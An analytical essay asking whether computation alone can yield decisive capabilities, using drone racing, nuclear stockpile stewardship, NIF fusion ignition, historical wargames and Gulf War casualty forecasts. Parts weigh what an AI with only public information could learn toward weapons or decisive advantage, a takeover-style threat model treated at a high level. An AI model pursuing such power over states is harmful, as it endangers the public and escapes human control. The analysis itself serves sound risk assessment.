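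This is the clearest evidence so far that strategically important findings can come from computation without physical experiments. Nobody had to build a device, order materials or gain access to a rival's computers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended, which suggests that they think the finding has practical consequences. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled financial markets.

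But the statement doesn't describe a decisive capability. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how close the findings are to a practical attack. Two companies also made such discoveries independently, which suggests a lead of this kind may be short. Safer standards already existed, but replacing the old cryptography in a very large number of systems takes time, and faster computation speeds up only part of that work.

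### Live systems and their defenders

An attacker with a perfect copy of a program may still not know which version a rival has installed, how the rival has configured it, or what else is connected to it. Practice on the copy can't reveal these details, because they depend on the current state of the rival's system. Some targets are also harder to copy because their software is secret or runs on equipment that the attacker can't buy.

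If an attack depends on five independent guesses about the live system, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33 per cent. The attacker can improve those odds by probing the real network, at some risk of detection.

An AI could also practise against simulated defenders. Self-play would make it very good at beating opponents limited to the moves in the simulator, but real defenders can do things the programmer didn't include, such as unplugging a server, restoring last week's backup or retaliating by some other means. Unlike chess, a conflict has no complete list of legal moves. Language models playing wargames have the same limitation.

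Defenders can also study exact copies, possibly before attackers do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and planned to limit its most powerful capabilities in that area to trusted testers at first. If those testers find the flaws an attacker would, they can repair some before the attacker has a comparable model. Each computer still stays vulnerable until its owner installs the update.

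### The simulation-to-reality gap

For most physical tasks, no exact simulator exists. A robot that performs well in simulation usually does worse in the world, and engineers call this loss the simulation-to-reality gap. If J is a measure of performance and π now stands for the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, the gap is

J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

To measure the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real world, engineers have to run the same policy on the same tasks in both. Training tends to widen this gap because it keeps the policies that score best in the simulator, and some of them score well only by exploiting the simulator's errors.

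A simplified example shows how a gap between simulation and reality arises. Suppose a drone must stop within 10 metres to avoid hitting a wall. If it brakes at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v, so its highest safe speed is √(20a). A drone trained in a simulator with a braking rate of 12 metres per second squared will learn to fly at 15.5 metres per second. If the real rate is only 8, it will need 15 metres to stop and will hit the wall.

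One remedy is to vary the simulator's physics at random during training, which roboticists call domain randomisation. Each practice flight uses different values for quantities such as mass, friction or braking rate, and the program looks for a policy that does well across the whole range:

maximise the average of J(π, ξ) over random values of ξ

where ξ stands for all of these quantities together. In the example, a drone that has to stop safely at every braking rate from 8 to 12 must fly no faster than 12.6 metres per second. It will no longer hit the wall, but if the true rate is 12, it flies 18 per cent more slowly than it could. A more sophisticated policy might lose less speed, because it could sense how well the drone was braking and adjust as it flew.

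This remedy needs very little new data, which makes it attractive to anyone who can't test in the open. But it still requires knowing roughly what range of values to use, and it covers only the quantities that the simulator contains. Before the Millennium Bridge opened, engineers could have varied its stiffness and damping in simulation as often as they liked without finding the sideways force of the crowd, which their models left out.

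Engineers can instead measure the real system and set the simulator to match, a method known as system identification. They record how the machine moves and look for the values of ξ that minimise the difference between the real and simulated motion. One braking test may be enough for the drone. If it stops from 10 metres per second in 4.2 metres, its braking rate is about 12 metres per second squared, and it can safely return to 15.5 metres per second. More complicated machines need more tests, partly because different combinations of values can fit the same recording, as they did for the two engineers who disagreed about a bridge's damping.

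System identification fails if the equations themselves are wrong. Perhaps air resistance changes the drone's braking rate at high speed and the simulator leaves this out. Engineers can then keep the simulator and add a learned correction to it:

next state = simulator's prediction + correction learned from real flights

The correction can compensate for a missing force even if nobody understands where the force comes from. But it is reliable only in conditions similar to those the data came from. For example, a correction based on braking tests at 5 and 10 metres per second may be wrong at 15.

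### Drone racing

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used such a correction to build Swift, a drone that raced against human champions. Each 75-metre lap passed through seven square gates in a space 30 metres long, 30 metres wide and 8 metres high. The human pilots steered by video from a camera on their drone. During the races, Swift used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer.

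Swift learned to fly in a detailed simulator that modelled propeller lift, air resistance and the motors. It earned rewards for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. Kaufmann and colleagues found that Swift performed poorly on the real drone after training only in simulation, unless they accounted for the differences between simulation and reality. The poor performance came mostly from errors in how the simulated drone moved and in the real drone's estimates of its own position.

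They therefore flew the simulator-trained policy around the real course while a motion-capture system tracked the drone precisely. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions to find errors in the simulated motion, and with the drone's own estimates to find errors in its perception. The motion errors were largely repeatable, so one correction for each situation was enough, but the perception errors varied from flight to flight, so the team modelled them as random. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

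A small amount of real data was enough for this. But the data came from the same drone on the same course, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors depend on the surroundings, the vehicle, the track and the sensors. Someone who had never been to the course could not have collected that data. To get the equivalent, a military planner would need a practice flight through the enemy's defences with precise tracking equipment already in place.

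Swift won 15 of its 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. A drone exactly as good as the pilots would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the races alone don't prove that Swift was better. But it also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Some of its advantage came from reacting faster, since its delay between sensing and acting was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, but its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs.

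Swift lost ten races: four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. It did not take its opponent into account and flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind. The human pilots could slow down to avoid a crash when they had a clear lead. They could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. A change in lighting could also make Swift's vision fail.

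Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with conventional methods that plan a path and then follow it. In an idealised simulation, with simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, those methods matched or beat Swift. Their performance collapsed when these assumptions no longer held. Someone relying on the idealised simulation could therefore have chosen the wrong method, which is a more serious mistake than overestimating the speed of the right one.

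### Learned world models

Some researchers train a neural network to act as the simulator instead of writing one by hand. The network, called a learned world model, learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. An AI then practises inside those predictions. Learned world models are most useful where nobody can write good equations, as with crumpled cloth or a busy street. They still need real-world data, since everything they contain comes from recordings, but an AI can reuse the same recordings for any number of practice runs.

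AI weather models work in much the same way, except that there are no actions to choose. Some of the adjustments that improved GraphCast's forecasts did so only by cancelling out that model's own errors. Similarly, an AI that searches a world model for the best plan can easily find one that works only inside the model.

A model trained on recordings can also get the effects of actions wrong. Drivers often brake hard just before a collision, so a model trained only on recordings of them might predict that braking causes collisions. Engineers can correct this by having a car brake at random on an empty test track and recording what happens. A model can make the same mistake about states, which tend to mobilise their forces when they already expect a war, but nobody can order mobilisations at random to find out how rivals would respond.

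## Nuclear weapons and fusion research without explosive tests

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Since then it has maintained its arsenal with computer models, laboratory experiments and the records of earlier tests. This amounts to a natural experiment in which a state with very able physicists and some of the world's fastest computers gave up its most informative source of real-world data.

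### The stockpile stewardship programme

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs the stockpile stewardship programme, which replaced explosive testing. Weapons designers had used simulation since the Manhattan Project. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that early calculations could show whether a design was feasible, but designers needed tests to prove that it worked. They then adjusted their models to fit the results. After testing ended, they could still design weapons in the same way but could no longer confirm with an explosive test that a design worked.

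The programme still collects a great deal of new data. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes how staff take warheads out of service each year, X-ray some and dismantle others to look for ageing and manufacturing faults. Researchers at other facilities X-ray moving mock-ups or study materials at extreme pressures. Scientists also run subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

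The programme also has the records of more than 1,000 past explosions. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* describes scientists combining these records with their simulations. A full test includes every force at work, even those no one has thought of, so it is more likely than experiments on separate parts to reveal an omission like the one in the Millennium Bridge model.

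Computing power has grown enormously, by a factor of about 100,000 between the mid-1990s and 2012. But finer simulations need a great deal of it. If programmers make a three-dimensional simulation ten times as detailed in each direction, it needs 1,000 times as much memory. It also has to move forward in steps of time one-tenth as long, so the total work grows 10,000-fold. In general, the work grows as the fourth power of the resolution, and a 100,000-fold increase in computing power improves the resolution only about 18-fold:

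(100,000)^(1/4) ≈ 18

Simulations cannot yet accurately model every relevant length and time scale, according to the National Academies. Designers therefore use simpler models with constants fitted to the old tests. The National Academies committee warned that these methods are "not predictive outside the range of the data" used to calibrate them. They may become invalid if the weapon's design, manufacturing process or even age changes.

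Engineers can keep the archive useful as warheads age by replacing old parts with nearly identical new ones, which brings a warhead back to the condition that the models describe. This is often easier than extending the models to cover an aged warhead.

However, making an identical part can be difficult. Manufacturers stopped producing Fogbank, a material used in one type of warhead, in the mid-1990s. When the programme needed more, recertifying the production process took substantial effort, and the laboratories finished only in 2008. The National Research Council blamed a loss of institutional memory. The test archive and simulations had not preserved everything that the people who made the material knew.

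### Margins and uncertainties

Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories report to the government on the condition of the stockpile and whether they think explosive testing needs to resume. They have to judge how far to trust calculations that nobody can check with a full test. In 2001 the laboratories began using a common method for this, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, found that NNSA had adopted it as its main method.

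The margin, M, is the difference between the best estimate of some quantity and the minimum value at which the system still works. The uncertainty, U, is how far off those two figures might be. Analysts then calculate the ratio

M/U

A ratio well above one gives high confidence, and a ratio near or below one gives much less.

A footbridge illustrates the method. Suppose engineers calculate that a bridge will start to sway with 200 people on it, and its owner expects crowds of up to 120. The margin is 80 people. If the calculation could be wrong by 40, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, and the owner can be fairly comfortable. If it could be wrong by 100, the ratio is only 0.8. The owner can then raise the margin by adding dampers or limiting the crowd, or reduce the uncertainty by taking measurements.

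The result depends on an honest estimate of U and, like any safety margin, covers only the errors analysts have allowed for. National Academies reviewers called the method "a sound and valuable framework" in 2009, but a senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, told them that putting numbers on the uncertainties was still only a goal.

### Tested designs and new ones

The 2012 National Research Council committee concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without explosive tests, if it kept paying for the necessary people, facilities and inspections. The programme's technical capabilities were better than reviewers had expected in 2002. The committee also thought that the nuclear weapon states could probably modify their weapons without tests, as long as the changes stayed within the range of designs they had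 already tested.

This is strong evidence that simulation can help to sustain a very complicated technology for decades. But it is a judgement by experts, not a measurement of how accurately the simulations predict. Inspections and laboratory experiments check many parts of the forecast, and the experts may well be correct, but no one has exploded a refurbished warhead to see whether the forecast was right.

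The committee was much less optimistic about new designs. It judged that Russia and China were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside their test experience without several large explosive tests. It also judged that other states seeking modern thermonuclear weapons could not be confident in them without large tests. In both cases, monitoring systems would probably detect the explosions. Russia and China have experienced designers and archives of test data, so a state without these would probably find it even harder to develop a new weapon by simulation alone.

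The recent debate about testing also involves the distinction between old and new designs. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, argued that the United States must test new weapons in the real world and not rely only on computer models. Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* quotes that argument and the opposite view of Scott Pappano, the nominee for NNSA deputy head, who would not advocate testing "based on the amount of data we have".

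In October 2025, Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said the planned tests would be "noncritical explosions", which test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion (Madhani, 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*). In March 2026, officials were still working out how to implement the order. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, told senators that he saw no need for warhead tests (Navy Times, 2026, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*).

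Wright repeated in May that explosive testing was unnecessary, although he and NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, acknowledged that the president could still choose it (Salem, 2026, *Wright*). Williams supported Wright's technical judgement but said the decision was also political. A test can send a signal to rivals even if physicists learn little from it.

The technical judgement could change if the arsenal changes. Williams (2026) told Congress in April that NNSA would no longer be defined solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on producing weapons. In *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico fears that new designs will either reduce confidence in the stockpile or create pressure to test. The group opposes the new weapons that O'Brien wants to test, but shares his doubt that computation alone can provide enough confidence in them.

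### The National Ignition Facility

Fusion research provides the measured result that stockpile stewardship lacks. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder a few millimetres long. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule containing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The aim was ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. The facility was also meant to help validate the computer codes used for nuclear weapons.

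From 2009 to 2012, Livermore and its partners tried to reach ignition in the National Ignition Campaign. They expected the laser's energy to be enough, and the best simulations predicted that their designs would ignite or at least produce substantial heating from fusion, but the experiments achieved neither.

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), a summary of outside reviewers' reports, rates the experiments on a scale where 1 corresponds to a million joules (1 MJ) of energy released as fusion neutrons. The best experiments had reached 0.1, while significant self-heating would have required about 0.3 to 0.5. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* reports that, with ten months of the campaign left, fusion yields had been no more than 20 per cent of those predicted, even after the scientists adjusted their simulations to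 compensate for known faults.

The laser itself worked very well, and so did the measuring instruments. Crandall lists four main problems with the predictions:

- The X-rays drove the capsule less effectively than expected.
- The capsule therefore imploded too slowly.
- Material from its shell mixed into the fuel under milder conditions than the models had predicted.
- The fuel was probably compressed unevenly.

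Scientists at one stage had to correct the simulated X-ray drive by up to 60 per cent to match the observed motion of the capsule. A better description of how the shell material behaves under pressure reduced the correction to about 20 per cent but did not account for the rest.

Some individual results were much closer to the target than the overall score. The compressed fuel reached 85 per cent of the required areal density, a measure of how much fuel lies along a line through the capsule, but only a third to a half of the pressure required for ignition. Fusion heats the fuel, and hotter fuel produces more fusion, so a modest shortfall can prevent ignition. A model with small errors in several quantities can therefore be badly wrong about the overall result.

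The reviewers were most concerned that the simulations were "of limited utility" in choosing the next experiments. This is a more serious problem than overestimating the yield. In the drug-discovery contests, calculations with large errors could still identify better molecules to test, but NIF's scientists could not rely on their models even to predict which changes would improve the results.

NNSA officials accepted that the fusion codes had been wrong. But Christopher Deeney, then a senior official in the stewardship programme, said that NIF's failure to achieve ignition raised no immediate concern about the stockpile, because scientists could tie the weapons codes to "the large number of historic nuclear tests" (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition*, Physics Today, 2012).

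His answer gives a rough measure of the archive's value. The same institution, with similar expertise and computers, was confident about weapons it had tested but wrong about a fusion experiment that nobody had yet made work. The archive may not explain the whole difference, though. NIF's capsules also had little margin, and some reviewers wondered whether the laser had enough energy at all. A weapon with a larger margin can tolerate a larger error in the model.

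### From failure to ignition

The laboratory needed ten more years of experiments. Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues (2014) reported that a different way of imploding the capsule had produced more fusion energy than the fuel had absorbed. This was still far less than the energy of the laser, most of which never reached the fuel. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a 2016 NNSA review said it was still uncertain whether NIF could achieve ignition in its existing form.

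Modellers used repeated experiments to correct their simulations. New instruments extracted more information from each laser shot, and scientists fed it back into the models, according to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*. They also changed the capsules and the cylinders around them. Because the models and hardware improved together, it is difficult to say how much of the later progress came from each.

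On 8 August 2021, a shot released 1.37 MJ of fusion energy from 1.9 MJ of laser light, a gain (fusion energy divided by laser energy) of about 0.7. This already counted as ignition by some measures of self-heating, but Andrea Kritcher of Livermore explained that the results of follow-on experiments varied with small differences in capsule quality and implosion symmetry. To predict a shot's result, scientists had to know the condition of the particular capsule as well as the intended design.

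On 5 December 2022, a modified design with a thicker capsule gave the first gain above 1. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024) reports 3.1 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5. Compared with the 2021 shot, the laser supplied about 8 per cent more energy and fusion released about 2.3 times as much. Because small improvements have large effects near this threshold, small errors in a model can make its predictions badly wrong.

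This time the forecast was much better. Before the shot, a Livermore team had estimated a probability of more than 70 per cent that it would ignite. Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, describe the method. They combined physics simulations with a neural network and used the results of earlier shots to estimate how much conditions were likely to vary. In outline, the calculation is

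P(ignition) = sum over θ of P(ignition | θ) × P(θ | past shots)

where θ stands for the conditions that differ from shot to shot, such as flaws in a capsule. Simulations estimate whether the new design would ignite under each set of conditions. Past experiments show how likely those conditions are. Without the experiments, the team could still have simulated thousands of possible shots, but would have had much less idea which of them resembled the next one.

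One success is weak evidence that a probability is accurate. Ignition favours the team's 70 per cent forecast over a 50 per cent forecast by only 1.4 to 1. The model also predicted the spread of results when scientists repeated the design, which is stronger evidence. But it was extrapolating only a short distance from a shot that had nearly succeeded, whereas the 2009 simulations had to predict conditions that no laboratory had ever produced.

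The NIF record therefore supports both sides of the argument about simulation. Once the team had the right data, they could use computation to learn something useful about an experiment nobody had performed. But getting that data took more than a decade of shots at a facility that cost $3.5 billion.

### An AI with only public information

The stewardship programme suggests that a state with an archive of test records can do a lot of weapons research without new explosive tests. An AI working inside a weapons laboratory might do more, by finding patterns in old records that people had missed or by choosing more informative experiments. An AI with only public information could learn the general physics and read the published fusion results, but it would lack the detailed test records and the codes calibrated with them, which are secret.

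Experts who oppose a return to testing argue that if the United States tested again, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). Those countries would have less to gain from testing if they could already learn the same things from computers and published physics.

The facilities are also hard to replace. NNSA requested $27.44 billion for its weapons activities in the 2027 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Much of that is for production rather than simulation, but the programme needs unique laboratories and skilled staff as well as computers. An outsider who ran a large nuclear test to get the missing data would probably be detected. By 2012, the international monitoring network could detect seismic signals from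 explosions well below one kiloton worldwide, unless the tester took steps to muffle them. In September, NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection further (NNSA, 2026), so work on detecting tests also still relies on real explosions.

For a country with no testing experience, the main obstacle to building the simplest type of fission weapon is obtaining fissile material, which simulation cannot supply. The National Research Council judged that such a country could confidently build one without a test if it had enough of the material. Such a weapon would be extremely dangerous, but it would hardly let its owner overpower states that already have large and more advanced arsenals.

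A decisive weapon would presumably have to be one that those states don't have, so no one would have an archive of tests for it. The weapons laboratories would be in much the same position as NIF in 2009. A far better reasoner might still need fewer experiments than NIF's scientists did. The 2012 reviewers thought the campaign relied too much on trial and error, and wanted more experiments designed to find out which parts of the models were wrong. Following that advice sooner might have saved years, but the scientists would still have had to fire the laser to find those errors.

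## Wargames and combat models compared with real wars

A nuclear test can show whether a device explodes, but whether a rival would give way to the state that owns it depends on people who are trying to win. Military planners study such contests with two kinds of simulation. In a wargame, people make the decisions for each side, and umpires, rules or a computer determine the results. A combat model has no players and computes losses and movements from equations, so an analyst can run it thousands of times, whereas most wargames are run only once.

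### Why many gamers avoid prediction

Many practitioners say wargames are not meant to predict wars. According to JAPCC, a NATO centre for air power, a game can show that something is plausible but can't predict outcomes with certainty. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) gives two of the reasons. War depends on thousands of small accidents that no commander controls, and planners understand some important things, such as the enemy's beliefs, too poorly to write rules for them.

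Luck can also decide a single game. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, describes a class in which a small fleet crushed a larger one because a ten-sided die came up one or two five times in a row. The chance of that is about three in 10,000.

Players also tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because nobody dies and the game ends at a fixed point. In a game at the college in 2000, the experts playing the national leadership made quick, aggressive decisions under pressure from the game's directors. This let the American side strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The organisers concluded that fast, networked command was a great advantage, but Rubel thinks the unrealistic leadership invalidated that conclusion.

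Rubel nevertheless argues that the usefulness of games depends on their predictive value. Most games concern the future, and people use them to choose what to do. If players conclude from a game that one choice works better than another, they are making a prediction about cause and effect, even if nobody can predict who will win. A commander who learns a false lesson from a game may do worse than one who never played.

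Wargame forecasts are hard to score against real wars because planners may act on a forecast and prevent what it predicted. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) describes a 1905 British game in which Germany invaded through Belgium and destroyed the French army before British troops could help. Because of this result, Britain reworked its plans for mobilising and crossing the Channel. When Germany did invade through Belgium in 1914, British troops arrived in time to help stop it.

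### The Naval War College and the war with Japan

The most famous success in wargaming comes from the US Naval War College. *America Adapting* reports that the college played 136 strategic and operational games between the world wars, 127 of them against Japan. Early players assumed that the American fleet would dash across the Pacific and win one great battle. As the college improved its treatment of supplies, players found that the fleet would need bases along the way, and the expected length of the advance grew from days to years. The college made this prediction well before the war, and it was right. The college still has the records, as the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) explains.

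Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the war, told students at the Naval War College in 1960 that people had played the war there in so many ways that nothing in it was a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the Kamikaze", Japan's suicide air attacks. But he was speaking long after the war, and *Wargaming* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion guide, calls the remark part of a myth about the games. The guide also lists Japan's skill at night fighting among the things the games missed.

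Caffrey's account suggests that the games included some night fighting. American intelligence about Japanese weapons and training was very poor, so the faculty gave Japan different strengths each year. One class would find the Japanese helpless at night but deadly with torpedoes, and another would find the reverse. Students had to discover their opponent's strengths during the game before risking a decisive battle. Engineers similarly vary a simulator's physics from flight to flight when they train a drone.

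A few months into the war, Nimitz sent two officers to find out whether any of the games had described the Japanese correctly. They found two that had and brought back the plans from those years.

Those two matches are less remarkable than they sound. If the faculty had varied only night fighting, torpedoes and the toughness of ships, making each strong or weak at random, there would have been eight possible combinations. Over 20 yearly games, the chance of at least one matching the real Japanese navy would have been 93 per cent, and the average number of matches would have been 2.5. The officers could not tell from the games which combination was right, so they needed wartime intelligence to identify the two that matched. The games did give them a plan that was ready when that intelligence arrived. They had no such plan for the kamikaze, because nobody had thought to include it in the games.

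The US Marines' wartime games could use fresh data from each battle. After a few island landings, their forecasts of casualties and of the time needed were so accurate that one marine called them "eerie". But the forecast for the next landing was badly wrong on both, because the Marines had assumed that the Japanese would keep to their earlier doctrine. Japan had instead switched to inflicting as many casualties as possible, a strategy it had developed after losing a wargame of its own.

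### Accurate details and wrong conclusions

A wargame can predict most of a campaign correctly and still mislead the people who rely on it. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its officers played a game called Otto. By early November in the game, they had destroyed 240 Soviet divisions, and 60 remained. By the same date in the real campaign, according to Caffrey, the Germans had advanced about as far and destroyed 248 divisions, but 220 remained. The game allowed for 300 Soviet divisions in total, but the real total was 468 because the Soviet Union had raised new ones when the war began.

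Japan's games before Pearl Harbor helped the attack succeed. In the first, the American side spotted the Japanese fleet while it was still far out at sea. The planners changed the plan and got much better results when they played it again, and the real attack achieved surprise. But the naval games left out politics. The attack gave Americans a sense of purpose that, in Caffrey's view, far outweighed Japan's temporary advantage. Anyone using a game to judge whether a weapon would be decisive could also overlook the political response.

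### Curry's review and selection bias

In *Professional wargaming*, the wargaming historian John Curry (2020) systematically checked a sample of declassified games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. He still considers such games invaluable for training and planning. The designs were on record before he compared them with events, which makes them better evidence than a participant's memories. But a sample of declassified games can't show how often games go wrong in general, because outsiders don't know how accurate the secret ones were.

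In a later lecture, *Tactical gaming the Ukraine War of 2022* (2024), Curry said that wargames have an outstanding record of modelling past conflicts but are less accurate about future ones. We would expect this if designers adjust their rules until the games reproduce the results of known battles.

Published successes are also a biased sample. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, a review of the research, found few published results and protocols. If 100 military staffs each play a game about a coming war, and each game has a 10 per cent chance of resembling the war by luck, about ten will resemble it. If only those ten are published, readers will see ten successes and none of the 90 failures.

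Some games also go wrong because people want a particular answer. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, list three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments exactly. They conclude that wargaming meets all three, but that this doesn't prove any particular game dishonest. Caffrey gives an example from Japan's preparations for the Battle of Midway. Umpires ruled that American aircraft had sunk two Japanese carriers, but an admiral put the carriers back into the game. In the battle weeks later, the Americans sank the same two carriers and two more.

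People can credit a game with a prediction it never made. Thomas Allen's book *War Games* implies that the Pentagon's Sigma games of 1964 predicted an American defeat in Vietnam. Caffrey reviewed the declassified reports and found that the games covered only the first several months of American involvement. In one game, the American side also bombed a long list of targets and mined North Vietnam's ports immediately, which the United States did not do in the war.

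### The game before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University ran a four-day wargame of an invasion. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick ran the game and played the two sides. On about the fifth day of fighting, they compared the game with the real war in *The Wargame Before the War*, published by War on the Rocks.

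Many of the Russian players' moves matched the real invasion. The players bypassed Kharkiv, advanced fastest out of Crimea and tried to reach Kyiv quickly. They also held back much of their firepower in the hope of an early surrender, which surprised many Western observers when the real Russian army did it. The number of air and missile strikes in the first 24 hours was almost the same in the game and the war.

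Those strikes had very different effects in the game and in the war. The Russian players aimed all of them at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and by the third day of the game they had virtually wiped out the air force. The real Russian commanders spread their strikes over many kinds of target, and on the fifth day of the war Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day. Lacey and his co-authors add that games can't easily include factors such as President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's leadership and its effect on Ukrainians' will to fight. The game also left out the strategic level of the war, including foreign support.

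The players made their moves before the invasion, but the authors published their comparison afterwards, when they already knew which moves had matched real events. They also gave the game some credit for events the players had only discussed, which makes it harder for a game to be wrong. Five days is also a short test. The authors expected the Russian army to absorb its early lessons and renew its advance, but by early April it had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv.

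Other games did worse. Curry's *Ukraine 2022* (2022), written three weeks into the war, reports that professional games had wrongly shown Ukraine falling quickly. A simpler game that Curry had designed some weeks before the invasion came closer to the real pace. He had taken rates of advance from historical tables, made cities slow to capture, and left the quality of untried Russian units unknown until they fought. He writes that the professional games, which used current intelligence, were better in every way except the accuracy of their results. He admits that his own result could have been luck.

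### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

Forecasts of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War are a fairer test, because several people published numbers before the fighting began. The table uses figures collected in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). Just under 400 Americans died, about 150 of them directly from enemy action, according to Brookings' *Counting Casualties*.

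| Forecaster | Date | Basis | American deaths forecast | Compared with 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Central Command medical staff | December 1990 | Military planning | 7,000 | 47 times too high |
| Joshua Epstein, analyst | December 1990 | Combat model | 1,049 to 4,136 | 7 to 28 times too high |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | Losses in earlier wars | 1,000 in the lower estimate | 7 times too high |
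| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | 15 January 1991 | Judgement of the two armies' quality | Fewer than 1,000 | Correct |

The last three forecasts were on record beforehand, while the military one comes from a journalist's later account of a briefing. Mearsheimer's forecast was the best, and he made it without a quantitative model, but he gave an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a specific number. He also expected the Coalition to win in a week or less.

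Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who built combat models, gave Congress his forecast of the Gulf War on 13 December 1990, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016). He considered several plans of attack, but according to the institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), he gave no casualty figure for a combination of them that might have come closer to what happened.

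Some of the errors came from a change of plan. In September 1990, the press reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded, apparently from the Defense Department's computer models. The estimate probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Fear of heavy losses then helped persuade the government to send more troops and go around the Iraqi flank, so this forecast too may have led to changes that made it wrong. But the change of plan can't explain all of the errors, because as late as mid-February, with the new plan in place, the army still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

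Epstein defended his model by saying that the Iraqis had not resisted: "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) shows that many did resist. The Iraqi units known to have fought back had at least 600 tanks, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. In one battle, three American cavalry troops destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire.

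Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes allowed the Coalition's new weapons to work as well as they had on the proving ground, and that neither the mistakes nor the weapons alone would have produced such a one-sided result. He draws partly on a detailed computer reconstruction of one battle, which analysts could rerun while changing one condition at a time. He concludes that without the Iraqi errors, Coalition losses might have reached or exceeded the forecasts. This is a good use of simulation, but the analysts could build the reconstruction only after the battle, and no observation can confirm what would have happened under different conditions.

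The forecasts could still have helped a government decide whether to fight, though they were a poor basis for planning how many hospital beds to send. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that the scholars were generally closer than the Pentagon, and that virtually all of them correctly expected a short war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

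### Lanchester's equations

Many combat models calculate losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the start of the First World War. Suppose that every unit on each side can fire at any enemy unit. Each side's rate of loss then depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here A and B are the numbers of surviving units, and a and b are the rates at which one unit on each side destroys the enemy's. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that

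aA² − bB²

stays constant during the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

If 1,000 units meet 800 equally effective ones, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, which is 600². The larger side therefore destroys all 800 and has 600 units left. If the smaller side is really 1.6 times as effective per unit, its strength is 1.6 × 800² = 1,024,000 against 1,000,000, and it wins with about 120 units left. If it is only 1.5 times as effective, the larger side wins with 200 left, so an error of about 7 per cent in this one constant is enough to predict the wrong winner.

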